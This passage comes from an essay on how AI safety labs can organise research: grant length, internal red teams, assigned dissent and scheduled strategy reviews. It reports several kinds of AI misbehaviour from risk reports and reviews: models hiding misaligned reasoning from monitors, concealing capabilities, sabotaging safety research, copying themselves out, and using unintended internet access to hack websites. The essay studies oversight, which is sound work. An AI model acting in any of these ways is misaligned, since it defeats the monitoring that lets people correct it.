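| Top 1 percent by citations | 97% | 44% |

The two groups' output was similar until four or five years after appointment, when the Hughes investigators pulled ahead. This fits the model well. A funder that compared the groups after three years would have found no benefit and might have cancelled the programme.

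The evidence that Hughes investigators took more risks is weaker. They published 35 percent more "flops", articles with a lower citation rank than anything they had published before appointment, but they also published more articles of every kind. When Azoulay and colleagues weighted the groups but did not compare changes over time, the investigators had about 31 percent more flops and about 26 percent more articles overall, so flops were only slightly more common per article. The evidence about topics is somewhat better. The subject keywords on the investigators' articles overlapped about 10 percent less with those on their earlier work, and a wider range of journals cited the articles.

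### How much of the difference was there already?

The science blog Nintil published the most detailed criticism of this study, arguing mainly that the effect is implausibly large and that the institute may simply have chosen better scientists. Before appointment, the Hughes investigators already had 2.3 times as many articles in the top 1 percent as the prize winners. By the end of the period, they had 2.65 times as many over their whole careers. Subtracting the earlier articles gives a ratio of about 3.0 for the years after appointment, roughly 30 percent higher than before. This unadjusted figure is closer to the simpler estimate of 44 percent than to the 97 percent that made the study famous.

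Nintil also prefers the simpler estimate, arguing that trends from before appointment distort it less. Azoulay and colleagues argue the reverse. They found that Hughes investigators were unusually productive just before appointment, which breaks the simpler method's assumption that both groups were on similar paths, and they introduced the weights to correct for this. The uncertainty is large in any case. The 95 percent interval around their weighted estimate runs from roughly 23 to 215 percent, which easily includes the simpler estimate.

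Weights can correct only for what the researchers could measure. The institute's judges also studied each candidate's work and plans in depth, and the statistical model accounts for only a small part of their choices. Nintil compares the problem to picking fund managers. Lucky and skilled managers can have equally good records at the start, but only the skilled ones continue to do well. Azoulay and colleagues reply that similar juries chose both groups and that the groups' earlier work was about equally novel. They add that universities nominated the candidates, so adventurous scientists couldn't simply apply. Nintil answers that universities know what the institute likes. Azoulay and colleagues concede that the judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to do something new.

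Even if the appointment had a true effect, its length might not be the cause, because the institute also provided money, prestige, freedom and expert feedback. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the institute's investigators published no more per dollar than NIH scientists did. They also cite separate research that found the appointment's prestige did little to raise citations of investigators' earlier articles. This makes prestige a less likely explanation, but money could still explain the effect.

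The contrast between the funders has also shrunk. Nintil notes that fewer than 10 percent of the NIH's standard grants now last three years or less, and that most run for about five. The NIH also offers Pioneer awards, which give scientists five years of generous support without requiring a detailed project plan. An evaluation of 35 winners found that their work was about as influential as that of Hughes investigators and more influential than that of matched NIH scientists. But for the same money, a set of ordinary grants produced more citations in total. The evaluation also has the same selection problem, since even the finalists who missed the award differed from the winners beforehand.

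### Longer grants without more money

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked US professors how they would change their research if they had just received a grant. They varied the grant's amount and duration at random to separate the effects of the two. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take on risky projects, but had no such effect on professors without tenure. Both groups were less inclined to hurry with a longer grant.

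Changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30 percent changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Larger grants made professors more likely to expand existing projects, and smaller ones made them more likely to branch out. The professors valued a 1 percent increase in money almost four times as much as a 1 percent increase in length, and on average they would give up about $50,000 for an extra year.

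These answers describe intentions, and people may not predict their own behaviour well, but the difference between tenured and untenured professors is consistent with Manso's theory. A three-year grant does little to protect someone whose employer will judge her after one year. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) describe a similar problem with small, short NIH awards that scientists use to prepare for a full grant. The next application depends on the results, so the scientists have a strong reason to publish quickly.

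A model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, which Nintil discusses, offers a theoretical case for short terms. In the model, a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and stopping the unpromising ones early. This assumes that the same projects are available whatever the funder does. Nintil objects that researchers who expect an early cut may never propose slow projects.

### What happens when a risky grant comes up for renewal

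In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. According to Azoulay and colleagues, the reviewers liked two and urged him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He received the grant but put almost all his effort into the third project. By his own account, his funding would have ended if he had failed. In 1984 the reviewers renewed the grant and wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

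Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined how such gambles usually turn out, using 103,164 cycles of standard NIH grants from 1980 to 2015. The NIH renewed about 45 percent of them. They measured risk in four ways from the articles each grant produced, and compared grants of similar length held by scientists with similar records at similar institutions.

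| Sign of risk | What it captures | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, compared with the safest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most and least cited articles | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | Later articles cite the work but not its sources | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Combinations of topics that are new to the scientist | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing out | Combinations of topics that similar grant holders did not propose | 4.0 points lower |

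The penalty for risky grants did not shrink at later renewals, so it compounds. If the NIH renewed safe grants half the time and risky ones 40 percent of the time, 25 percent of the safe grants but only 16 percent of the risky ones would survive two renewals. Scientists on their first grant faced a larger penalty, while members of the national academies seemed to face a smaller one.

Novel grants, meaning those that used recently invented combinations of topics, were more likely to be renewed, by about as much as risky grants were less likely. An organization can therefore welcome fashionable new subjects and still penalize scientists who take risks. Scientists who had told the NIH they would move into a new area, and were funded to do so, faced about the same penalty when they moved as those who had not announced the move.

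Azoulay and Greenblatt don't claim that risk caused the lower renewal rates. They could see only funded grants that produced at least one article, so the biggest failures are missing. Some scientists also may not have applied for renewal. A penalty could also be sensible, since some risky work is bad. But among renewed grants, the riskier ones mostly led to more citations in patents, which suggests that the NIH may have set the bar too high for them. Azoulay (2023) has proposed randomized trials of the NIH's review process, which would be a better test.

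### Employees with urgent questions

AI safety groups have published no comparable measurements, so anyone setting terms for a safety team has to work from the theory and from biomedicine. Urgency is the most obvious difference. Suppose a safety team's results might stop mattering after any period, because models have changed or the company has already made the decision they were meant to inform. If d is the chance that the work still matters one period later, the expected gain from trying the new method in the example is

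−0.16 + 0.08 × d ÷ (1 − d).

This is positive only if d is above two thirds. A team working alone should therefore stay with the safe method if its work has more than a one in three chance of becoming irrelevant each period. If four teams could use the result, exploring would remain worthwhile until that chance reached two in three. Urgency is therefore a better argument against experiments that would help only one team than against ones whose results the whole lab would use.

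The length of a funding term matters because it determines how many attempts a team gets. The Hughes investigators took four or five years to pull ahead, but some AI experiments take weeks. A team that can try out and evaluate a monitoring tool in six weeks gets four attempts in about six months. Other projects, such as a new training method that needs its own tooling, may take most of a year to produce one informative result, so a six-month term would be too short for them.

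The model also assumes that the safe method will keep working as well as it does now. In alignment this is doubtful, because methods that work on today's AI systems may fail on more capable ones. If the safe method's success rate fell from 0.5 to 0.3 after the first period, trying the new method would produce 1.24 expected successes over three periods, compared with 1.10 for staying with the safe one. Urgency and rapid progress therefore don't always favour the main agenda.

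Long terms are more valuable to researchers employed by a lab than to grant applicants, but they are also harder to guarantee. Nintil reports that 80 percent of unsuccessful Pioneer applicants pursued their idea at least in part, often with other grants. But a safety researcher whose employer ends her project usually has no other funder to ask, and she can't take the company's models with her. She also can't enforce a promise of more time. OpenAI reassessed the Superalignment team's compute every quarter despite a four-year pledge. A credible term would need a written end date, named staff and reserved compute. It would also need some assurance that a failed project won't count against her at her next performance review, because Myers and Tham's results suggest that time without job security changes little. The drug company GSK gave its small research units three-year terms, but few AI labs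 would find it easy to leave a team alone for that long.

Tolerating early failure may require continued support for the researcher but not for the project. In the example, exploring is worthwhile because the team gives up the new method after one failure. If it had to keep using that method, it would average 0.34 successes per period and never catch up, however long the term. The Hughes institute similarly funds people and lets them drop projects that aren't working. If a safety researcher's monitoring tool failed in the third month of a two-year term, she would keep her compute and choose what to try in the remaining 21 months. Some people would waste that time, which is why Manso's contract still pays for success at the end.

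## Internal red teams and assigned dissent

Longer funding terms give an unpopular approach time to produce results, while an internal red team tests the main agenda. If the team finds a serious flaw, leaders have a reason to move people and compute elsewhere. Some organizations instead use assigned dissent, in which someone has to argue against a plan whether or not they think it is wrong.

The best-documented red team of this kind in AI is at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and most public information about it comes from the company and its staff. The quantitative evidence comes from experiments with students and managers. Another case, from Israeli military intelligence, is known mainly through press reports and a former officer's account.

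### Attacking a model, a technique or an agenda

In AI, red-teaming usually means attacking a model. Testers might try to get it to help with a crime or reveal private data. A lab can attack its own techniques and research agendas in the same spirit, but the results affect different decisions. At the lab that believes in interpretability, the three would look like this:

| Target | Question | What a bad result should affect |
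|---|---|---|
| A model | Can a user trick it into causing harm? | Whether to release it |
| A technique | Does an interpretability tool find a flaw that the red team planted? | How far to rely on the tool |
| An agenda | Will tools of this kind be good enough before models become dangerous? | How much staff and compute interpretability gets |

A failed technique doesn't necessarily count against the agenda. If an interpretability tool misses a planted flaw, the leaders may conclude that the lab needs better tools and therefore more interpretability research. The red team would have found a real fault, but the researcher who wants to build monitoring tools would be worse off.

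A finding threatens an agenda only if it suggests that a different approach would do better. The monitoring researcher objects that interpretability will mature too late, and no single experiment can settle that. But a red team could ask the leaders to write down what they expect their tools to do by a certain date and what they would change if the tools fell short.

### Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team

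Evan Hubinger announced Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which had two other members, in January 2024. Anthropic had asked the team to attack the company's alignment techniques and evaluations, and to show by experiment how its alignment strategies could fail. Hubinger described the job as trying to prove to Anthropic, if it was true, that its plans wouldn't work and that it needed to change course substantially. He wrote that if a serious and sceptical search found nothing extremely dangerous, that would be some reassurance but no guarantee.

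This mandate covers techniques and, at least on paper, agendas. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Red Team, which concentrates on drawing out what models can do, according to a comment in the forum thread *Frontier Red Team, Alignment Science, Finetuning, and Alignment Stress Testing*. Hubinger's team assesses whether the tests used to decide if a model needs stronger precautions are good enough, and whether the company's promises about how to respond to the results are adequate. It does not run those tests itself.

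Much of the team's research involves building models that misbehave in known ways, then checking whether safety methods detect or remove the behaviour. Researchers call these models "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory mice. In some of its early experiments, ordinary safety training failed to remove the bad behaviour.

A lab can easily spoil such tests by adjusting a safety method until it works on a particular model organism, because success on that model is then weak evidence that the method works on others. Hubinger made the team responsible for deciding which examples colleagues could practise on, and expected to hold back some of the more natural ones. A red team therefore needs the right to withhold test examples from the people whose work it tests.

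The team also reviews documents under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle catastrophic risks as its models improve. In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger explained that the version that took effect in October 2024 required Anthropic to seek feedback from internal teams on each report about a model's capabilities or safeguards. This feedback would inform the final decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. Hubinger called his team a "second line of defense", after the people who run the evaluations and build the safeguards. He didn't mention any requirement for the decision-makers to reply to the feedback.

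The team could also reach people above the chief executive. In Filan's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a December 2024 podcast interview, Hubinger said the team had written a report for Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust before the release of Claude 3. The Trust is a group without a financial interest in Anthropic that was due to gain control of the board. By then the team had about eight members and was heavily involved in defining the capability levels that would trigger stronger precautions, and in asking whether the company was testing for the right threats.

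Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4, which took effect in July, relies on regular Risk Reports and includes rules for external review. In April, version 3.2 had already given the Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. These powers concern external reviewers, but the internal team was also still reviewing Risk Reports in 2026. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a draft of the team's review of the February report on Claude Opus 4.6.

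### The review of the 2025 sabotage report

The team's most visible review came from a practice run in which Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would take harmful actions of its own accord that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. The company examined nine ways this could happen, such as the model tampering with safety research or copying itself out of the company's control, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". Its own Stress-Testing team and METR each reviewed the assessment.

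Both groups had access to evidence beyond the report and could read the passages that Anthropic cut from the public version. The internal team's access to those passages was not special, because the company's technical staff could generally read them too. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, says that the internal team checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. It disputed some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, likewise write that both reviews agreed with the report's assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

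In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR mainly disputed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR found the claim too vague about which tasks it covered. It also thought the model could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that would never appear in the text it writes while working on a problem.

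That text was weaker evidence than it seemed, because Anthropic's training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in it. METR also rejected the argument that a misaligned model would gain little by hiding its capabilities, since such a model might mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity. Still, METR considered significant harm from Opus 4 unlikely and agreed that the overall risk was very low.

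METR raised 17 minor and six significant issues with an earlier version. Its published review lists nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new, so Anthropic's revisions and answers resolved more than half of the original 23. Bowman and colleagues write that they largely agree with both reviews but do not accept every concern. They think more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements.

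It is harder to tell whether the reviews changed any decision. They couldn't have stopped the release, because Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and the authors didn't finish the main draft until August. The report was also not binding, since Anthropic had judged Opus 4 to be below the level at which its policy would require one. Anthropic says its edits after the reviews mostly clarified the existing situation and did not introduce new safeguards.

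The clearest change was in training. Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the report and working with both review teams supported changes meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. When it trained two later models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic moved away from the kind of pressure that had made Opus 4's reasoning less trustworthy. It acknowledged that staff had misunderstood one another about this pressure, and that this became clear only when METR asked about it. So outsiders found the only flaw for which there is a record of a question leading to a change in practice, even though an internal team assigned to look for such flaws was reviewing the same report. The internal team may have achieved other things that Anthropic hasn't published.

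The exercise also produced ideas for improvement that didn't depend on anyone disagreeing. Bowman recalls that writing the report revealed a file permissions problem that nobody had been tracking but that mattered for two or three of the nine dangers. It also showed that an interpretability method Anthropic had not prioritized could make part of its case much stronger. The report lists further projects, including automatic monitoring of most internal use of Anthropic's models, which the company thought could cut the risk more than tenfold if the monitor could intervene. These improvements are useful, but a company can make all of them without changing its research agenda.

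### Does the team question Anthropic's core beliefs?

When Hubinger publicly asked what Anthropic should do differently, an outside researcher replied that the Stress-Testing team might never challenge the beliefs underlying the company's strategy. The team had shown that ordinary safety training could fail against a deceptive model. But Anthropic was already investing heavily in interpretability and probably expected to need more than ordinary training, so the result didn't conflict with its plans.

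The researcher praised the team's work and suggested two findings that would conflict with those plans. The team could show that interpretability has serious limits, for instance that its tools miss a model deliberately deceiving its developers. It could also show that AI systems doing alignment research make mistakes that spoil the results and are hard to catch. Anthropic might have to reconsider a large part of its work after either result.

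Hubinger had said in advance that he would read every reply but probably answer none, to avoid revealing anything private. His description of the job is the closest thing to an answer. He listed identifying any place where Anthropic might be making a safety mistake as one of the team's core responsibilities, and told Filan that the team questions whether the company is looking for the right threats. This shows that the team is allowed to challenge core beliefs, but not how often it does so or what happens afterwards. Even if an internal memo changed the company's position on interpretability, it could remain confidential for years.

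The same researcher suggested that a red team could write its own case that a model is dangerous, which the company's safety staff would have to answer. When a red team only criticizes another group's case that the model is safe, that group decides which questions matter. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic's authors chose the nine dangers. The reviewers could object to the list, but they were still responding to Anthropic's account of the problem.

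Later reports have attracted similar criticism. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) attributes the higher rating to increased uncertainty and welcomes how much the company disclosed. But he complains that Anthropic essentially concedes several of his objections in the report without changing its conclusions. He also doubts that ruling out the listed dangers is much evidence against unlisted ones, because the company chose the list and prepared for what was on it.

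The most damaging example thezvi gives concerns monitoring. Part of Anthropic's argument was that it would notice if its models misbehaved badly. Yet thezvi points out that in one evaluation, models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. A reviewer who examines only the logic of a safety argument can miss this kind of failure, so someone also has to check whether the safeguards are running.

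The Trust had the power to request an external review of the August report but hadn't used it. The report did include an official review by Claude, which raised a concern that thezvi also raised. This is an odd form of dissent, since the company trains and controls Claude, and Claude belongs to the family of models under assessment. But such a review takes few resources, and a company could run one on every research plan.

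### Experiments on assigned and authentic dissent

The Stress-Testing team shows how a company can set up a red team, but it offers no comparison with a company that lacks one. Experiments provide that comparison on a much smaller scale. For *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan asked small groups of MBA students to analyse a business case and recommend a strategy, using one of three methods.

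In devil's advocacy, half the group wrote a recommendation and listed its assumptions. The other half attacked it, and the first half revised it until everyone could accept the result. In dialectical inquiry, the critics had to go further and build a rival recommendation on opposing assumptions. The two halves then debated which assumptions to keep before settling on a strategy. The consensus groups were told to air their differences and talked until everyone agreed.

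Judges rated both the recommendations and the assumptions from the two conflict methods above those from the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy did. That's encouraging for pluralism, because an agenda depends on its assumptions, and a group that has to build a rival plan comes closer to researching an alternative than one that only criticizes. Building a rival plan also resembles the proposal that a red team should write its own case.

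However, people in the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to work with their group again and more accepting of the decision. This matters because a research organization needs people to carry out the plan for years after the argument ends. Practice may help. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy, and Consensus Approaches to Strategic Decision Making*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) repeated the comparison with 120 middle and upper-middle managers. The conflict methods again led to better performance, and groups did better and reacted more favourably once they had some experience with their method.

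*Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990), a meta-analysis, compared these methods with a different baseline, in which decision-makers receive an expert's plan without criticism. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the uncriticized plan, but the results for dialectical inquiry were inconclusive. The advantage that Schweiger and colleagues found for dialectical inquiry is therefore less well supported than the general finding that a plan benefits from having a critic.

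None of this shows that the critic should play a role. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared groups in which one person sincerely disagreed with groups in which someone was told to play devil's advocate. In three versions of the role, the other members knew that the advocate held the assigned view, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or did not know what the advocate believed. Sincere dissent stimulated more and better thinking than any of the three.

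The first version is the most informative because the advocate believed the argument and everyone knew it, yet assigning the role still seems to have weakened the argument's effect. Perhaps people treat an assigned argument as a step to get through before the real decision. A colleague who objects without being asked takes a risk, which may give the others more reason to wonder whether they are wrong.

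*Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (Nemeth, Connell and colleagues, 2001) reports a related experiment in which people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for the view they already held. An organization could therefore leave a devil's advocacy session more confident in its plan without good reason. The risk is greater for leaders with strong views, who may take pride in having listened to the other side.

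*Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) used more realistic participants and measured something closer to research. In the study, 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three and could request more information before making a decision. In some groups all three had initially preferred the same option, while in others one person had preferred a different one. Half of the groups also used devil's advocacy. People tend to request information that supports what they already believe, and genuine disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did.

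These findings are compatible. An assigned critic is usually better than none, and a sincere one is better still. But Nemeth and her colleagues mostly measured what people thought, not how well they decided. All of the experiments were also short, and nobody's career depended on them. At work, sincere dissenters may face penalties such as a worse performance review or a reputation for being difficult.

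The best argument for making dissent someone's job is that a red team member can voice the kind of doubts Shlegeris thought some Anthropic staff were keeping to themselves, without having to explain why she is being disloyal. An organization can get some of the advantages of both assigned and sincere dissent by assigning people to look for flaws but letting them reach their own conclusions. Anthropic does roughly this, since its team may endorse a report, whereas a devil's advocate has to oppose it.

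### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israeli military intelligence has relied on assigned dissent for much longer than any AI lab. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israeli analysts had considered an attack very unlikely, largely because they believed Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had better long-range weapons. After the war, the intelligence directorate set up a small unit to argue against the directorate's assessments. Israelis often call it Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely".

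The unit looked well designed. Yosef Kuperwasser (2007), a former head of the directorate's research division, describes it in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*. Its officers were experienced, known for original thinking and respected by the analysts they criticized. They wrote papers that contradicted the analysts' assessments and examined unlikely but dangerous changes, even when nobody else in the defence establishment expected them. Their memos went directly to the director of military intelligence and to all the major decision-makers.

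By 2023 the prevailing assessment was that Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, was deterred from a major war and wanted to improve economic conditions there. Hamas had largely stayed out of two recent rounds of fighting between Israel and a smaller group, Islamic Jihad, which seemed to support this view. According to reports in the Israeli press, the head of the devil's advocate unit challenged the assessment several times in the weeks before October 7 and warned that Hamas might start a confrontation. The warnings reportedly reached senior intelligence officers and, by some accounts, military and political leaders. On October 7, Hamas led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel.

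Leaders were warned that the main assumption could be wrong, but the warnings don't seem to have specified a date or an invasion on that scale, so leaders couldn't tell from them when to reinforce the border. The official assessment remained in place, and the army's inquiry, released in 2025, traced the failure to beliefs about Hamas that intelligence officers had held for years.

Nobody outside the directorate can say for certain why the leaders weren't persuaded, but a permanent devil's advocate has a built-in problem. Its objections are weak evidence, because it would probably have objected anyway. Suppose that an assessment has a probability f of being wrong, and that a critic objects to wrong assessments with probability a and to correct ones with probability b. After an objection, the chance that the assessment is wrong becomes

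f·a ÷ (f·a + (1 − f)·b).

If f is 0.2, three kinds of critic would have the following effects:

| Critic | Objects if the assessment is wrong | Objects if it is right | Chance it is wrong after an objection | Chance it is wrong after no objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Objects to nearly everything | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Seldom objects | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

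The second critic catches the most mistakes, but its objections give a leader hardly any more reason to worry. An objection can still make a difference if the leader reads the argument and checks the evidence, but busy people often respond only to the fact that someone objected. An objection from the third critic would be alarming, but its approval means little because it also approves most of the bad assessments. For the same reason, Anthropic employees' endorsement of the company's 2025 report is hard to interpret without knowing how often they refuse to endorse one.

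Sincere dissent fared no better in Israel. *Israel Knew Hamas's Attack Plan More Than a Year Ago* (Bergman and Goldman, 2023) reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained a plan of about 40 pages for an attack much like the one Hamas carried out in October 2023. In July 2023, an analyst in the signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised her work but thought the scenario was imaginary. She insisted it wasn't, and colleagues supported her.

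She believed what she said, had specific evidence and hadn't been assigned to disagree. But the colonel could end the discussion by being unconvinced, and apparently nobody had to explain in writing what would change the assessment. The experiments compare the effects of dissent on people who have to listen to it, whereas in a hierarchy the people who most need to hear an objection can move on to the next item.

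This is still a single case, and hindsight distorts it. The public knows about warnings that came true, but not how many others the unit issued over 50 years that came to nothing. Unlike most researchers, intelligence officers also face an enemy who is trying to deceive them, although alignment researchers do worry that models might deceive them.

### What makes leaders take notice

These cases and experiments suggest four conditions for influence. Each of the critics below met some of them.

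| Critic | Independence | Access | Leaders' duty to answer | Sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Stress-Testing team | Employees of the company | Confidential evidence; reports to the board and the Trust | Had to seek feedback under the 2024 policy | Free to endorse or object |
| METR in 2025 | No financial relationship with Anthropic | Confidential evidence, interviews and written answers | None, but the authors revised the report | Free to endorse or object |
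| Israel's devil's advocate unit | Separate from the analysts, but in the same directorate | Direct line to the top | None known | Job was to oppose |
| The Israeli analyst | Junior to the colonel | The attack plan and intelligence on the exercise | None known | Believed the warning |

Independence means that the people responsible for the plan can't punish its critics. If the head of interpretability decides on the red team's promotions, its members will probably concentrate on small faults. The team could instead report to the board, or to an executive who doesn't run any of the research. It also needs its own compute, because otherwise it would have to ask the leaders for the resources to prove them wrong, as the Superalignment team did.

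Outsiders are more independent but often know less. Even METR's review was not entirely independent, because METR had received a draft of the internal one. If both groups rely on the same evidence and the second has read the first one's reasoning, their agreement is less informative than agreement between two groups that worked separately. An organization could have each group submit its conclusion before seeing the other's, as with the approvers of research proposals.

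A red team needs access to staff as well as documents. METR found the problem with Opus 4's training by asking knowledgeable staff questions that the written report didn't answer. A red team reviewing a research agenda would also need the records of failed experiments, since published results tend to make a method look better than it is. Access to decision-makers is just as important. The Israeli unit's memos reached the people in charge, who nevertheless kept the assessment.

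The Israeli critics seem to have lacked a right to an answer. A useful rule would require leaders to respond in writing to each major objection within a few weeks. They could accept it and change something, reject it and give a reason, or fund a test and say in advance which result would change their minds. A leader who writes "we expect the tools to find planted flaws in our largest model by June" makes a claim that others can check in July. Leaders could then return to the objection at the next strategy review.

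A written answer can also be a formality. As thezvi's criticism suggests, an organization may concede an objection and keep its conclusion anyway. The board or a similar body should therefore count how many objections led to changes. If a red team has raised 20 objections to an agenda in two years, and the leaders answered all of them politely but never ran a test or moved a researcher, the team is probably not affecting the agenda. The leaders might have been right every time, in which case the red team needs different members.

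The last condition is that some of the critics really hold the view they argue. A lab that believes in interpretability should put at least one or two people on its red team who doubted the approach before they joined, and let them choose what to attack. The lab needs to have hired such people, and they should be free to change their minds. If a known sceptic is convinced after examining the tools for six months, that is better evidence than approval from someone who always believed in them. After a few years on a red team, members may come to share the lab's assumptions or turn into professional opponents, so some of them should probably rotate back into ordinary research.

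A red team that meets all four conditions can still fail to change the plan if leaders have no better option. Suppose leaders think interpretability has a 50 percent chance of working and monitoring has a 20 percent chance. A strong critique lowers their estimate for interpretability to 30 percent, but they sensibly continue with it because monitoring still looks worse. If a small group had already spent a year on monitoring and raised its chances to 40 percent, the same critique would have led them to switch.

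## Scheduled strategy reviews

A scheduled strategy review sets a date when leaders have to reconsider objections to the research agenda. Without a review, those objections are easier to ignore, and the agenda tends to continue because nobody has decided otherwise.

The evidence on reviews includes one classic laboratory experiment, a drug company's figures on its own projects, and two AI labs' accounts of how they changed direction. Neither lab says that a scheduled review was the reason.

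### The parts of a review

A review needs a date, a question, evidence, a judge and a list of possible outcomes. Leaders should settle all of these before anyone knows the results. At the lab that believes in interpretability, they might look like this:

| Part | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 December, or sooner if a new model defeats the tools | Other business always seems more urgent |
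| Question | Should interpretability keep 30 of the lab's 60 researchers, given what else they could do? | The team reports that it has made progress, and everyone moves on |
| Evidence | The tools find seven of ten planted flaws, and more than a colleague finds by reading the model's output | The team picks the measure on which it did best |
| Judge | Two senior researchers from other teams and one outsider | The person who started the agenda decides whether it was a mistake |
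| Outcomes | Expand, continue, change, stop, or move ten people to monitoring | People see a choice only between more of the same and closure |

The right date for a review depends on how long the work takes to produce information. In the example based on Manso's model, a review after two periods would have stopped the new method too early. GSK gave its small research units three years. With frequent reviews such as OpenAI's ranking of its projects, the date and the judges are known in advance, but as Mark Chen describes that ranking, leaders don't decide beforehand what evidence they will use.

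Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a public example of agreed evidence. In February the company set a goal of getting better at finding ways around its own filters against chemical and biological weapons. By January 1, 2027, its internal method was supposed to match what the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws, could find together. Anthropic said in advance that it would write a report comparing the two sets of findings. It completed the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. It also keeps an archive of completed or meaningfully modified goals, which makes it harder to change a goal quietly.

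But Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal included no consequence for missing the date. The goal was also easier to review than a research agenda, since nobody had to decide whether finding flaws in the filters was worth doing.

### Escalation of commitment

The choice of judge matters because of escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action after choosing it. Barry Staw demonstrated it in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), an experiment in which 240 business students played a financial executive at a struggling company. Half first chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million in extra research funding. They then read five years of results for both divisions, in which their chosen one had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. The other half made only the second decision, after reading that a different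 executive had made the first.

| Average amount for the division chosen earlier | It had done well | It had done badly |
|---|---|---|
| The participant had chosen it | $9.2 million | $13.1 million |
| Another executive had chosen it | $8.4 million | $9.4 million |

The students who had inherited the choice gave the struggling division slightly less than half of the total. Those who had made the choice themselves gave it about $3.6 million more. Giving a struggling division more money can be reasonable, because it may need the money more, but that doesn't explain the difference, since both groups knew the same facts. The students who gave more most likely wanted to justify their first decision.

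These were students with imaginary money, and real executives usually know much more about what they have chosen. So it makes sense to let the originator of an agenda present the case and answer questions, but someone else should decide. That person shouldn't depend on the originator for promotion or be a rival who would receive the staff if the agenda closed.

Independent review is harder to arrange for the main agenda than for a junior researcher's project. Someone else has to approve the junior researcher's funding, but the leaders who would normally review the main agenda are the people who chose it. An organization could instead ask its board, outside scientists or a research head from another division to review it.

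### How Google DeepMind's team left sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team changed its main agenda without an independent judge. Neel Nanda leads it within Rohin Shah's larger safety team.

When a language model processes a word, its internal activity is a long list of numbers, and people can seldom interpret a single number on its own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites this list using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to a concept, such as a city or a grammatical error. The SAE then tries to rebuild the original numbers from the active features, and the error in the rebuilt list shows how much it has lost.

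In an early update, a Google DeepMind team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team mostly measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active features. It improved on this measure, but it wasn't clear how much the improvement mattered. Perfect accuracy seemed unattainable, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable.

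Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tried a practical task. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, such as detecting whether a model is only pretending to be aligned, they should already make something new possible. It would be enough for an SAE to come close to well-made standard methods while working in a genuinely different way.

The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests to one of Google's smaller open models. The standard method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each number in the model's internal activity. The SAE version could use only a few features. The team expected this limit to help, because a classifier with fewer inputs should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

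To test this, Smith and colleagues trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples and tried them on 3,850 from different sources. Many of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are texts meant to bypass a model's safety training. Four jailbreaks appeared in training, and two others appeared only in the final test. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as one to count the words in a dangerous question.

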